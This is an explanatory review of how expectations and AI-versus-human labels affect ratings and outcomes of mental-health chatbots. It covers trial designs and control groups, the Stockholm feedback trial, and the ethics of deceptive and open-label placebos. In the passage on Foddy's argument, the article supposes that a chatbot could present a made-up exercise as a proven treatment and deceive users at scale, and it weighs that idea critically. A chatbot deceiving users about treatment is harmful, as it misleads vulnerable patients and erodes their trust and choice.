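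The chatbot ELIZA's average empathy rating was below 2 out of 7 in every group, even among people who had heard a kind description of it. What people had heard made no reliable difference to the ratings.

Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think the AI cares are more positive towards it, which makes its replies more positive in turn. This happens because a language model tends to continue a conversation in the tone it already has. A trusting user might describe a bad week frankly and get a warm answer, which seems to confirm that the chatbot cares. A suspicious user might ask what it is trying to sell, get a stiff answer, and take the stiffness as evasion. ELIZA's fixed rules do not adapt to tone, and its conversations showed no such feedback.

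The researchers scored how positive or negative each message was. When people concluded that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and its replies grew more negative as the conversation went on. There is weaker evidence that users and the chatbot made each other more positive, because the chatbot's messages grew slightly more positive with people who concluded it was caring, but those people's own messages did not.

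Even the downward trend comes from only those 16 people. It also groups them by what they concluded, which the researchers did not assign, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused their suspicion rather than resulted from it. Each person had only one conversation, and the survey asked what they thought of the chatbot and how demanding the task was, but not whether their mental health had improved.

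### Ratings that follow the sales pitch

If a description can make people rate the same chatbot differently, it might also hide real differences between chatbots. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying both the model and its description. They gave each of 162 people one of six language models, ranging from weak to strong. An introductory page described the model accurately, as a stronger one, or as a weaker one. Someone might use GPT-3.5 while believing it was the much more capable GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

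Before they started, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people whose model had been undersold (an effect size of 0.66). After three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained. The quality of the finished work rose with the model's actual strength (standardized coefficient 0.44). How the model was described had no detectable effect on quality (0.14, which could easily be chance).

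Morabito and colleagues also looked at what made people change their opinion of a model as they used it. On two rating scales, the quality of people's work predicted almost none of the change (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11). Whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and whether they had become more confident in working with it (0.47 and 0.36) predicted much more.

This comparison puts performance at a slight disadvantage as a predictor. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. Such noisy grades cannot predict much, whereas "met my expectations" is already close to a rating of the model. Still, the basic result is hard to dismiss, because the same grades did differ between strong and weak models.

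The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent many short orders and submitted answers close to the model's own wording. People with an undersold model wrote longer messages and collaborated more. This made no measurable difference to the quality of the acronyms. It might matter more in therapy, where patients have to do the exercises themselves and may leave too much to a chatbot they think is brilliant.

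*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) describes a similar bias against models that sound inferior. In an experiment with 365 people, those who picked an "eco-friendly" small model were less satisfied than those who picked a large one. Because participants chose their own model, part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. Such biases can also affect the models themselves, since developers use people's ratings to train them.

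### Supportive messages labelled human or AI

People expect to do better with a puzzle or a computer mouse when they are told an AI is helping, but they tend to find a comforting message less comforting when they are told an AI wrote it. To show this, researchers have to separate who wrote the message (its actual source) from who the reader thinks wrote it (its believed source).

In the experiment reported in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), participants described an emotionally difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Each reply was labeled, correctly or incorrectly, as coming from a human or an AI. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that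 when every label was true, people felt equally heard by both. The AI label had roughly cancelled the benefit of the chatbot's better wording.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports the same two effects for answers to medical questions on an online forum. Readers found ChatGPT's answers more empathic than physicians' answers (effect size 0.56), and found any answer more empathic if they thought a physician had written it. ChatGPT's answers under a physician's name got the highest ratings.

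*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of label experiments, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as human, so only the label could make a difference. People rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Readers also found a reply less comforting if they merely suspected that a human had used AI to write it.

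The penalty was largest for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. Readers may accept that a program can understand a problem but doubt that it can care about one. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* fits this explanation. Readers rated the same medical advice as more empathetic (an effect size of 0.27) and more reliable (0.28) when it was labelled as human rather than AI, but no easier to understand. Advice credited to a human and an AI together was rated no better than advice credited to an AI alone.

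The label matters in longer exchanges too. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used a series of increasingly personal questions designed to help strangers become close. Across two studies with 492 participants, people felt closer to an AI than to human partners in the deeper conversations, but only when they thought the AI was human. The AI's advantage apparently came from disclosing more about "itself".

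Not every study finds a clear penalty for labelling advice as AI-written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. AI-written advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and human-written advice 3.58, whatever the label said. The effect of the label did not pass their strict test of significance, and they conclude that the wording matters much more than the label.

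This result is less of an exception than it appears, because labelling the AI-written advice as AI lowered its average from 4.13 to 3.91. That is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the penalty for medical advice. Festor and colleagues' participants were also judging advice meant for somebody else. A label probably matters more to someone who has just described her own troubles and wants to know whether anyone cares.

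*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an advantage of 0.55 for the AI's wording in short empathic replies. That is larger than a penalty of 0.2 to 0.3, so an honestly labelled AI could still match a human writer or do better. But in the 2026 paper, AI support had an advantage only among people who had chosen it, and many would not choose it. In the experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people tended to prefer a human even though they rated the AI's empathy higher.

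### From ratings to symptoms

Whether the label "AI" helps or hurts seems to depend on what people think AI is good at. They expect it to be fast and clever but not to care, so the label raises their hopes for a task and makes sympathy less convincing. A patient might expect a chatbot's exercises to be well chosen and still feel that its encouragement is empty. In that case, telling her that it is an AI would raise her expectations of the exercises but weaken her bond with it.

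It is less clear how this would affect her anxiety. An anxiety questionnaire resembles the ratings in these experiments because the patient fills it in herself, and hope can affect her answers. But it asks how she has felt over the past days or weeks, not how much she liked the helper. The emotions that Rubin and colleagues measured are closer to what the questionnaire asks about, though they measured them just after people had read a reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also describes a study in which people opened up emotionally in a 25-minute conversation. They benefited whether they thought they were talking to a human or an AI, so part of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words.

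A more direct test has to vary the label during treatment and measure symptoms. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports such a test in 263 adults with social anxiety disorder.

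## How much of an AI's clinical benefit comes from expectation

The comparison groups in a trial like this determine what we can learn from it about expectation. Suppose the anxiety scores of people using a therapy chatbot fall by an average of 10 points in eight weeks, and we know why. Three points came from natural recovery, including unusually high scores drifting back towards normal. Four came from attention and expectancy, because the chatbot answered whenever users wrote and told them that people like them usually improve. The other three came from specific content, such as an exercise in which users test a frightening prediction.

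Researchers see only the 10 points and the improvement in the comparison group they chose, never this breakdown. In this invented example, the comparisons would be as follows.

| Comparison group | What it shares with the chatbot group | Its improvement | Chatbot's apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Natural recovery | 3 | 7 |
| Education leaflet | Natural recovery and a little hope | 4 | 6 |
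| Sham chatbot | Natural recovery, attention and expectancy | 7 | 3 |
| Human therapist | Natural recovery, attention, expectancy and useful content | 10 | 0 |

One trial could report a benefit of seven points and another a benefit of zero for the same chatbot, and both would be right.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list subtracts only natural recovery, and may not subtract all of it. People who know that help is coming may put off steps they would otherwise have taken, such as seeing a doctor. If chatbot users improve by ten points and people on the waiting list improve by two instead of three, the chatbot's apparent benefit rises from seven points to eight.

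A leaflet gives people something to do and some reason for hope, but it doesn't respond to them. Comparing an AI with a leaflet therefore removes a little of the effect of expectancy from the measured benefit, and almost none of the effect of attention. If the leaflet contains good exercises, the comparison also removes some of the effect of the AI's content.

To control for expectation, a sham chatbot would have to match the real one in speed, warmth, reminders and confidence while leaving out the exercises. If users notice that the sham isn't addressing their problem, they lose hope, and the difference in outcomes between the two chatbots still includes some of the expectancy effect. If the sham's friendly questions help users rethink a problem, it is also delivering treatment, and the difference understates the benefit of the exercises.

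Comparing an AI with a human therapist shows whether the AI could replace the therapist, but not why either one helps. They could get equal results for different reasons. For example, the therapist might inspire more hope and the AI might choose better exercises. Two useless treatments would also get equal results, so such a trial also needs an untreated group.

None of these comparisons measures expectancy by itself, because none of them varies only what patients believe.

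### Therabot and its waiting list

The best-known trial of a language model as a therapist compared it with a waiting list. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College built the chatbot, Therabot, and trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question distressing thoughts and change what they do about them. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 had access to Therabot and received daily prompts to use it, while the other 104 waited. The Therabot group could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

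The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the Therabot trial, gives the average changes on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22. People who only waited therefore improved 43% as much as the Therabot group at four weeks and 53% as much at eight.

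The other 3.5 points at four weeks combine the effects of attention, expectancy and content, which the trial cannot separate. The same applies to its results for anxiety (effect size 0.84, 95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) and worries about weight (0.82).

Therabot's users received a lot of attention. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, which ran the trial. They also rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. Some users also heard from staff, who read the chatbot's messages after it sent them and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

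Expectancy probably favoured Therabot as well, because participants had responded to online advertisements and knew which group they were in. The Mental Elf adds that about 27% were already receiving other treatment, which could have helped both groups improve.

Pill placebos offer a rough guide to how much expectation might contribute. In the pooled trials described earlier, patients given placebos improved by about 0.2 standard deviations more than untreated patients, roughly a quarter of Therabot's effect on anxiety. But a chatbot, unlike a pill, can converse with a patient for six hours, so expectation's share of its benefit could be much larger. The Dartmouth centre itself calls for a trial with an active control. In August 2026, Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* reported that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies.

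### Trials with stronger comparisons

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closer to using a sham chatbot in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 44 adults to ChatMind, an AI that follows solution-focused therapy, in which the therapist helps a client find a small next step. Another 60 used ordinary ChatGPT, with instructions to treat it as a therapy chatbot and talk about whatever was bothering them. A third group of 43 only filled in questionnaires.

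After three weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The two chatbot groups differed by only 0.19 points, so ChatMind's therapeutic structure had no detectable added benefit.

Expectation shouldn't get credit for the whole improvement, because ChatGPT can suggest a sensible next step even without special instructions. Comparing ChatMind with it therefore removes the effect of useful content as well as the effects of attention and hope. The trial was also small. Kuta and colleagues had planned its size around a very large effect (1.24), and on a second depression questionnaire neither chatbot did significantly better than no treatment. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

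A much larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among 995 distressed university students in Israel. Reichman University, where the lead researcher works, says the study was a collaboration with the Kai.ai platform. After 12 weeks, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, anxiety had improved 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list.

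Those two figures imply that group therapy and waiting were only 0.02 points apart, so the group therapy, led by human therapists, had no visible benefit for anxiety in this trial. Comparing Kai with it therefore removes no more of the effect of expectation than comparing Kai with the waiting list does, and Kai's advantage could still come largely from attention and hope.

Researchers can also compare two AI therapies based on different theories. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a 2026 trial from the Stockholm group, 102 adults with social anxiety either spent four weeks with one of two AI therapists or were on a waiting list. One therapist offered CBT and the other psychodynamic therapy, which looks for unconscious conflicts behind symptoms. Anxiety fell by 0.72 standard deviations with CBT and 0.79 with psychodynamic therapy. We would expect such similar results if attention and hope produced most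 of the benefit, but both kinds of content might also be useful.

The waiting-list group in that trial improved by 0.54. Neither AI did significantly better than the waiting list by the end of treatment, and only the psychodynamic one did a month later. In the research group's six-arm trial, people on the waiting list hardly improved, so a treatment that produced the same improvement would have looked much more effective there.

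All these differences affect pooled results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an average advantage over control groups of 0.40 for depression in ten trials, but only 0.03, effectively zero, for anxiety in eight trials. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises another review, of 18 chatbot trials, which found advantages of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Of those 18 trials, five used waiting lists, two gave the control group no treatment, seven gave it books or other information, and none is listed as using a sham chatbot.

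Most of this evidence also concerns older technology. *Efficacy of AI-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy interventions for anxiety and depressive symptoms* found 16 randomized trials from 2018 to 2025, and only one used generative AI, which composes its own replies. Four trials compared the CBT program with an AI that did not offer CBT. Such an AI is closer to a sham treatment than a leaflet is, provided that participants found it as engaging as the CBT program and thought it as likely to help.

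### What the 2026 protocol finds missing

*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for reviewing these comparisons. According to the plan, nobody has yet catalogued the controls used in trials of language-model chatbots or judged whether those controls suit each trial's question. Researchers often do not explain their choice of control, and they use labels such as "usual treatment" or "education" inconsistently. Some compare a highly engaging chatbot with minimal educational material, which can make the chatbot look better than it is. Existing reporting guidelines do not specify which control suits which aim.

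According to Druart and colleagues, a good control may need to match the chatbot in appearance, notifications and interactivity as well as in time and attention. For each trial they plan to record whether the researchers justified the control, who knew which treatment each person had, and whether the design accounts for placebo responses and placebo effects. Placebo responses and placebo effects need separate answers because a waiting list accounts for natural recovery but not for the expectation of improvement.

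Their list of planned data does not include whether each trial asked participants how much they expected to improve. That seems a serious gap, because a sham chatbot can look exactly like the real one and still lead participants to expect less improvement. The plan appeared in March 2026, before the team had begun its full screening of studies, so it does not include a count of the trials that failed to ask.

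### The Stockholm trial

Hlynsson and colleagues varied what patients believed but kept the course of treatment the same. Their patients, who had social anxiety, spent nine weeks working through nine online modules based on a Swedish self-help book, with exercises in facing feared situations. Patients in four of the six groups also received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

Four of the six groups received feedback, which a human wrote for two groups and an AI wrote for the other two. In each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about whether a human or an AI wrote it and misled the other. The fifth group did the course without feedback, and the sixth was on a waiting list. Each group had 43 to 45 people.

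An OpenAI language model (GPT-5.1 after the first weeks) drafted the AI feedback. A licensed psychologist read every message before it went out and changed none of them. Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback, and ten of them were students in their last term of clinical training. The therapists did not know which patients believed an AI was writing. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. Afterwards, the researchers offered to reveal who had written the feedback, and only about a fifth of participants wanted to know.

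Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers asked 349 applicants to rate the treatment's credibility and likely benefit twice, once imagining feedback from a human and once from an AI. The average rating was 35.0 for human feedback and 30.0 for AI feedback. Most applicants (74%) rated human feedback higher, while 14% rated AI feedback higher.

If those expectations had carried over into treatment, patients who thought an AI was writing to them should have improved less. The table shows the differences between groups' scores at the end of treatment on the trial's main questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 68. Higher scores mean more anxiety, so a positive difference means the first group in the comparison did worse.

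| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback by AI minus feedback by human | 1.15 | −3.62 to 5.91 |
| Believed source AI minus believed source human | −0.73 | −5.52 to 4.06 |
| Course with feedback minus course without | 0.96 | −4.69 to 6.60 |
| Any treatment minus waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 |

The course clearly worked better than waiting. Patients who were told that an AI was writing their feedback ended up very slightly less anxious than those who were told it was a human, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Whether the researchers had told the truth about who was writing also made no detectable difference. Patients reported about as many negative effects, such as extra stress, with AI feedback as with human feedback.

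The researchers mainly aimed to show that AI feedback was "non-inferior" to human feedback, meaning at most 3.32 points (0.30 standard deviations) worse, which was the largest disadvantage they would tolerate. The interval for the difference reaches 5.91 points, so they could not rule out a disadvantage larger than 3.32 points and did not establish non-inferiority. This result does not show that the AI was worse. A further analysis gave a probability of about 79% that the two were within 3.32 points of each other, 17% that the AI was worse by more than that, and 4% that it was better by more than that.

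Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the obstacle to AI-supported treatment may be what patients expect rather than how well it works. They may be right, but their trial was too small to show much about the effect of belief. They planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263, and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire.

A rough calculation suggests that any effect of the label would be small. The five-point credibility gap is about half a standard deviation of the ratings, and the large synthesis of psychotherapy studies found a correlation of 0.18 between expectations and improvement. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, and the label changed expectations as much as imagining a different source did, the expected difference would be about 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 standard deviations. That is about one point on this questionnaire, and an interval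 that extends almost five points either side of the estimate is too wide to distinguish such an effect from none.

The deception also only partly worked. At the end, the researchers asked patients who they thought had written the feedback, on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). The average was 46.5 among patients told it was a human and 26.5 among those told it was an AI. Patients who received AI feedback under a human label averaged 34.8, so they mostly suspected an AI. Only patients correctly told that a human was writing leaned towards a human, with an average of just 58.3.

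Some patients were much more convinced. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) quotes Per Carlbring, the trial's senior researcher, as saying that some who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that their therapist had chosen the right profession.

On average, though, the deception moved belief by only 20 points out of 100. If symptoms change in proportion to belief, going from certainty about an AI to certainty about a human would have five times the effect that the trial measured, with an interval five times as wide. That interval would run from about 28 points in one direction to 20 in the other, while the effect of the whole treatment was less than 14. This estimate is crude, partly because patients gave their guesses only at the end, when their own progress may have influenced them. But it shows how little we can learn from the trial about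 people who are sure of the source.

Also, the feedback itself may not have helped. Patients who did the course alone ended with an average score of 24.4, and those with feedback averaged 26.2. If comments on homework make no difference, it can't matter much who writes them. But only 20 of the 44 people working alone gave final data, and the interval is wide enough that feedback could have improved scores by almost five points. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether the source had no effect because the feedback had none, or had an effect too small to detect.

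The psychologist's review also limits the result. The psychologist changed nothing, so the patients read exactly what the AI had written. But the review would have stopped a harmful message, and without it a rare bad reply could reach a patient. Carlbring told the university that the study did not show that AI could replace psychologists, and that it did not test an AI working entirely on its own.

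The participants may also have been unusually open to AI, because the recruitment material mentioned it and people who strongly object to AI may not have applied. Even so, nearly half said they would prefer feedback from a human. The researchers didn't register the trial publicly until April 2026, as recruitment ended, so readers can't use the registration to confirm that the researchers chose the 3.32-point margin in advance. Carlbring reports receiving fees from OpenAI within the previous three years.

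The average final scores look worse for the AI than the 1.15-point estimate does. They were 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with human feedback, a difference of four points. (Stockholm University gives the human-feedback score as about 26.) These averages include only the 48 people in each group who completed the last questionnaire. Judging from their average improvements, the human-feedback group started about 1.4 points lower, at 38.4 compared with 39.8. Adjusting for starting scores reduces the difference to 3.12 points.

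The main analysis also used the weekly scores of the 80 people who did not complete the last questionnaire, in effect projecting their progress to the end of treatment. Including them reduces the difference to 1.15, presumably because scores under the two kinds of feedback differed less among the people who dropped out.

This adjusted figure is the better estimate if earlier scores explain who dropped out. But if some patients found the AI's feedback useless, got worse and stopped answering before any questionnaire recorded the change, the analysis would project an improvement that never happened, and the true difference would be larger. With 45% of the final scores missing, the error could be large.

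These results can be reconciled with the Swedish escitalopram trial, in which a false description roughly halved the improvement, because that description concerned the drug itself. In the feedback trial, patients could believe that an AI was commenting on their homework and still expect the course to work. People on the waiting list had no course to place their hopes in, so the 13.64 points by which treatment did better than waiting may include a substantial effect of hope, even if it makes no difference who seems to write the feedback.

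### Human counsellors presented as AI

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, compared support from a chatbot with support from people, and presented both to participants as an AI. They recruited 90 young adults in China, nearly all of them students, with at least mild anxiety. For four weeks, 30 had two one-hour text conversations a week with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. Another 30 had the same number of conversations with trained undergraduates. The last 30 had no treatment.

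Both treated groups thought they were talking to an AI, so the label could not give either group an advantage over the other. The table shows average anxiety scores, calculated from the paper's reported starting scores and changes, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

| Group | Start | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Human presented as AI | 9.2 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
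| No treatment | 8.8 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

People who used the chatbot stopped improving after two weeks, while those with human counsellors kept improving. But in the main analysis, neither group was significantly less anxious than the untreated group at the end. The human group's larger improvement (3.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the chatbot group) was also partly due to its higher starting score, which left more room to fall. By week four, the two treated groups were less than half a point apart.

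The groups differed more clearly in how much they thought the treatment had helped. People with human counsellors rated it 63.7 out of 75 on average, and people with the chatbot rated it 54.0. In interviews, people often described the chatbot's approach as formulaic, while the most common complaint about the human counsellors was slow replies.

The journal published the reviewers' objections alongside the article as *Review Reports*. One reviewer objected mainly that the researchers had selected these 90 people from a larger project using criteria they had not registered in advance. This could have biased the results in ways that nobody can now measure. Huang and colleagues accepted the criticism and relabelled the study as exploratory.

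Reviewers also objected that the first version left out the three people who had dropped out, all from the human group. Without them, the human group did significantly better than the untreated group. When the researchers included them and assumed their anxiety had stayed at its last recorded level, the advantage was no longer significant. Because the result depends on three people, it is weak evidence that the counselling worked.

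Another objection was that the counsellors had practised imitating an AI's style of communication, which may have suppressed the warmth and flexibility that people value in human therapy. Some participants did find the counsellors' language mechanical. Huang and colleagues agree that the trial may therefore underestimate the gap between real human therapy and an AI. But GPT-3.5 was several generations old when the article appeared, and a newer model might have done better.

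The check on what participants believed was also weak. The researchers questioned six people in a pilot study, but in the main trial they relied on none of the 27 people who completed the human counselling having spontaneously said they suspected a human. Participants can have doubts without mentioning them, and in Stockholm many revealed theirs only when asked for a rating.

If the participants did all believe they were talking to an AI, the ten-point difference in perceived benefit must come from the conversations themselves. The trial then can't show how much the label mattered, because nobody in it thought they were talking to a human. The conversations were also the Chinese students' whole treatment, whereas the Swedish patients in Stockholm had a complete course of exercises regardless of who wrote their feedback.

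## Placebos given with and without deception

The patients in the Stockholm trial had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them about parts of their treatment, unlike a patient whose doctor gives her sugar pills and calls them medicine. Doctors and philosophers have long argued over whether helping the patient can justify such deception. The same question arises for a chatbot, which could easily describe a made-up exercise as a proven treatment.

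### The case against deceptive placebos

The American Medical Association warns in its code of ethics that secretly giving a patient a placebo may undermine her trust, damage her relationship with her doctor and harm her health. If she finds out, she may doubt her next prescription, including one she badly needs. According to *Lay perspectives of the open-label placebo rationale*, some patients may disengage from healthcare. Deception also takes a decision away from the patient, because if she knew the pills were sugar, she might ask for something else, see another doctor or wait.

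An asthma trial shows how a placebo could lead to medical harm. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes how 46 patients responded to albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, and to three alternatives. Albuterol raised the amount of air they could force out by about 20%, compared with a rise of about 7.5% after a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture or no treatment. But patients reported 45% relief with the placebo inhaler, close to the 50% they reported with albuterol, and only 21% with no treatment. A patient who felt that much better might delay taking the drug she needed.

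The AMA allows placebos if the patient agrees in general terms. For example, a doctor could say that some of the capsules over the next two months will be inert, without saying which. The Incidental Economist's *Placebos, deception, and cost-effectiveness* calls this a "back door", presumably because the patient can still respond to each capsule as if it were real. The AMA also tells doctors not to give a placebo merely to placate a difficult patient, and points out that reassurance and encouragement can have a similar effect. The warm weekly replies on the social anxiety course offer this kind of reassurance and encouragement.

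Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical* reports that in 2006 a committee of the AMA's House of Delegates heard testimony that a patient's knowledge of the placebo "would nullify the placebo effect". The proposed policy went back to the ethics council for redrafting.

The AMA's rule covers only treatments that the doctor believes to be placebos. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander et al., 2010) cites a US survey in which about half of the doctors prescribed drugs that they thought had no specific effect on the patient's condition. The rule would require those doctors to tell their patients, but it would not require this of a doctor who believes that vitamin injections cure tiredness, even if nearly all her colleagues disagreed. The bioethicist Anne Barnhill, in *Clinical Use of Placebos* (2012), compares this rule with a stricter one, under which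 doctors would have to follow the medical community's consensus about which treatments have a specific effect.

One reason to leave the judgement to the doctor is that the consensus can be wrong, and an experienced doctor may notice this first. But the patient cannot tell whether the doctor is right, and she would probably want to know that most experts regard the injection as a placebo. The stricter rule also suits chatbots better, because a developer can check what a chatbot tells patients against the published evidence, whereas it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to believe sincerely in a treatment.

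### Foddy's defence of deception

The philosopher Bennett Foddy, in *The Ethical Placebo*, argues that deceiving a patient with a placebo can be acceptable even though deceiving patients is usually wrong. He imagines a doctor, Susan, whose patient John has a viral eye infection that will clear up by itself. She gives him salt-water drops and tells him they will ease the discomfort but not reduce the redness. She believes this because she expects a placebo effect. She does not explain how the drops work, and John assumes they work like other eye drops he has used. Susan has not lied, but Foddy accepts that she has deceived him.

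Foddy defends the deception by arguing that it leads John to a belief that comes true because he holds it. Foddy compares this to telling a nervous father that his wedding speech will go well, which gives him the confidence to do so. John also came to Susan for relief, so she is pursuing his goal rather than imposing her own. He has not consented to every step, but Foddy points out that patients do not consent to the choice of thermometer either.

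Foddy sets strict conditions. The false belief must be necessary for the benefit, and there must be no other treatment a reasonable patient might choose. The doctor may promise only relief from symptoms and must not use the placebo to get rid of the patient. If John asks what is in the drops, Susan must admit they are a placebo, because a second deception would protect her rather than help him.

The thermometer comparison is the weak point, because John would not care which thermometer Susan used but might well care that his drops were salt water. Foddy himself expects that patients who find out may be embarrassed or angry, and he advises against telling them after they recover. If John would object on learning a fact about his treatment, withholding it takes a choice away from him, even if he gets the relief he came for.

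Few real cases would meet Foddy's conditions. The woman with social anxiety would not qualify, because there are exercises that treat her condition. Foddy's main practical example is depression, which he thinks would qualify if Irving Kirsch is right that antidepressants work entirely through the placebo effect. Kirsch's view is disputed, and Foddy acknowledges that doctors could often offer therapy or exercise instead.

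Foddy's conditions for deceptive placebos would be even harder for a chatbot to meet. Its users can ask at any hour what an exercise is based on, and under Foddy's rule it would have to answer truthfully. One user could then publish the answer for the others. Foddy also relies on deceptive placebos being too rare to damage trust in medicine generally, but a chatbot that deceived its users as a matter of policy could do so millions of times.

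His argument depends most on deception being necessary. He found almost no evidence that open placebos work as well as deceptive ones, and he doubted that any would appear, because researchers would have to deceive the comparison group. Researchers have since come closer to producing such evidence than he expected. *Providing open-label placebos remotely* (Kube, Hofmann and colleagues, 2021) cites a pain experiment in which an open placebo with a good explanation did not differ in effect from a deceptive one.

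Schaefer, Zimmermann and Enck (2023), in *A randomized controlled trial of effects of open-label placebo*, compared open placebos with double-blind ones in hay fever and found no difference. Patients in a double-blind trial know that they may be getting a placebo, so this is not quite the comparison Foddy had in mind. One experiment also does not prove that the two kinds work equally well, but if they do, deception fails the first of Foddy's conditions.

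### What patients hear about an open-label placebo

Spille, Fendel and colleagues (2023) recount in *Open-label placebos* that in 1965 Park and Covi gave psychiatric outpatients sugar pills and told them what the pills were. The patients improved, but the study had no comparison group, and hardly anyone followed up the idea for 45 years.

Kaptchuk and colleagues then ran the first randomized trial comparing an open-label placebo with no treatment. They recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a long-lasting condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed digestion. Before patients were assigned to groups, a doctor or nurse told each one that the pills contained no medication. The explanation took about 15 minutes and made four points that have become the standard rationale for open-label placebos: the placebo effect is powerful; the body can respond to pills automatically, as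 Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell; a positive attitude helps but is not necessary; and taking the pills faithfully is critical.

The 37 patients in the placebo group then received a bottle labelled "placebo pills" and took two pills twice a day. The other 43 got no pills but had equally long and friendly appointments. The table shows the average results after three weeks.

| Outcome | No treatment | Open-label placebo |
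|---|---|---|
| Overall change (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 35% | 59% |
| Fall in symptom severity (500-point scale) | 46 | 92 |
| Gain in quality of life (100-point scale) | 5.4 | 11.4 |

The difference in overall change, the main outcome, was 0.79 standard deviations. Only the difference in quality of life could easily be due to chance. Most patients seem to have believed what the staff told them. When the researchers asked what was in the pills, 29 people answered. Only one thought it might be a test medication, though five said they did not know.

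Because both groups had the same appointments, friendly attention cannot explain the difference. Disappointment among the untreated patients might explain some of it, although 29 of the 38 who answered a question about this said they were not disappointed. Patients may also have reported improvement to please the staff. The advertisement offered "a novel mind-body management study", which probably attracted people who were ready to believe in such a treatment.

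### Sixty trials together

*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 randomized trials with 4,648 participants. Most trials used pills, but others used nasal sprays, skin creams or decaffeinated coffee. Three trials tested two versions of the explanation, for a total of 63 comparisons.

| Comparisons included | Number | Effect size | 95% interval |
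|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| People with a diagnosed condition | 24 | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Healthy people | 39 | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Self-reported outcomes | 55 | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes | 17 | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Suggestive rationale | 55 | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Plain rationale | 8 | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

Open placebos therefore help on average, and patients appear to benefit more than healthy volunteers, who have less to gain. The effect in patients is well below the 0.79 of the first trial, and also below the 0.88 and 0.72 found in two earlier meta-analyses. Fendel and colleagues suspect that researchers published the positive results first and the disappointing ones later. Most of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and half lasted a week or less.

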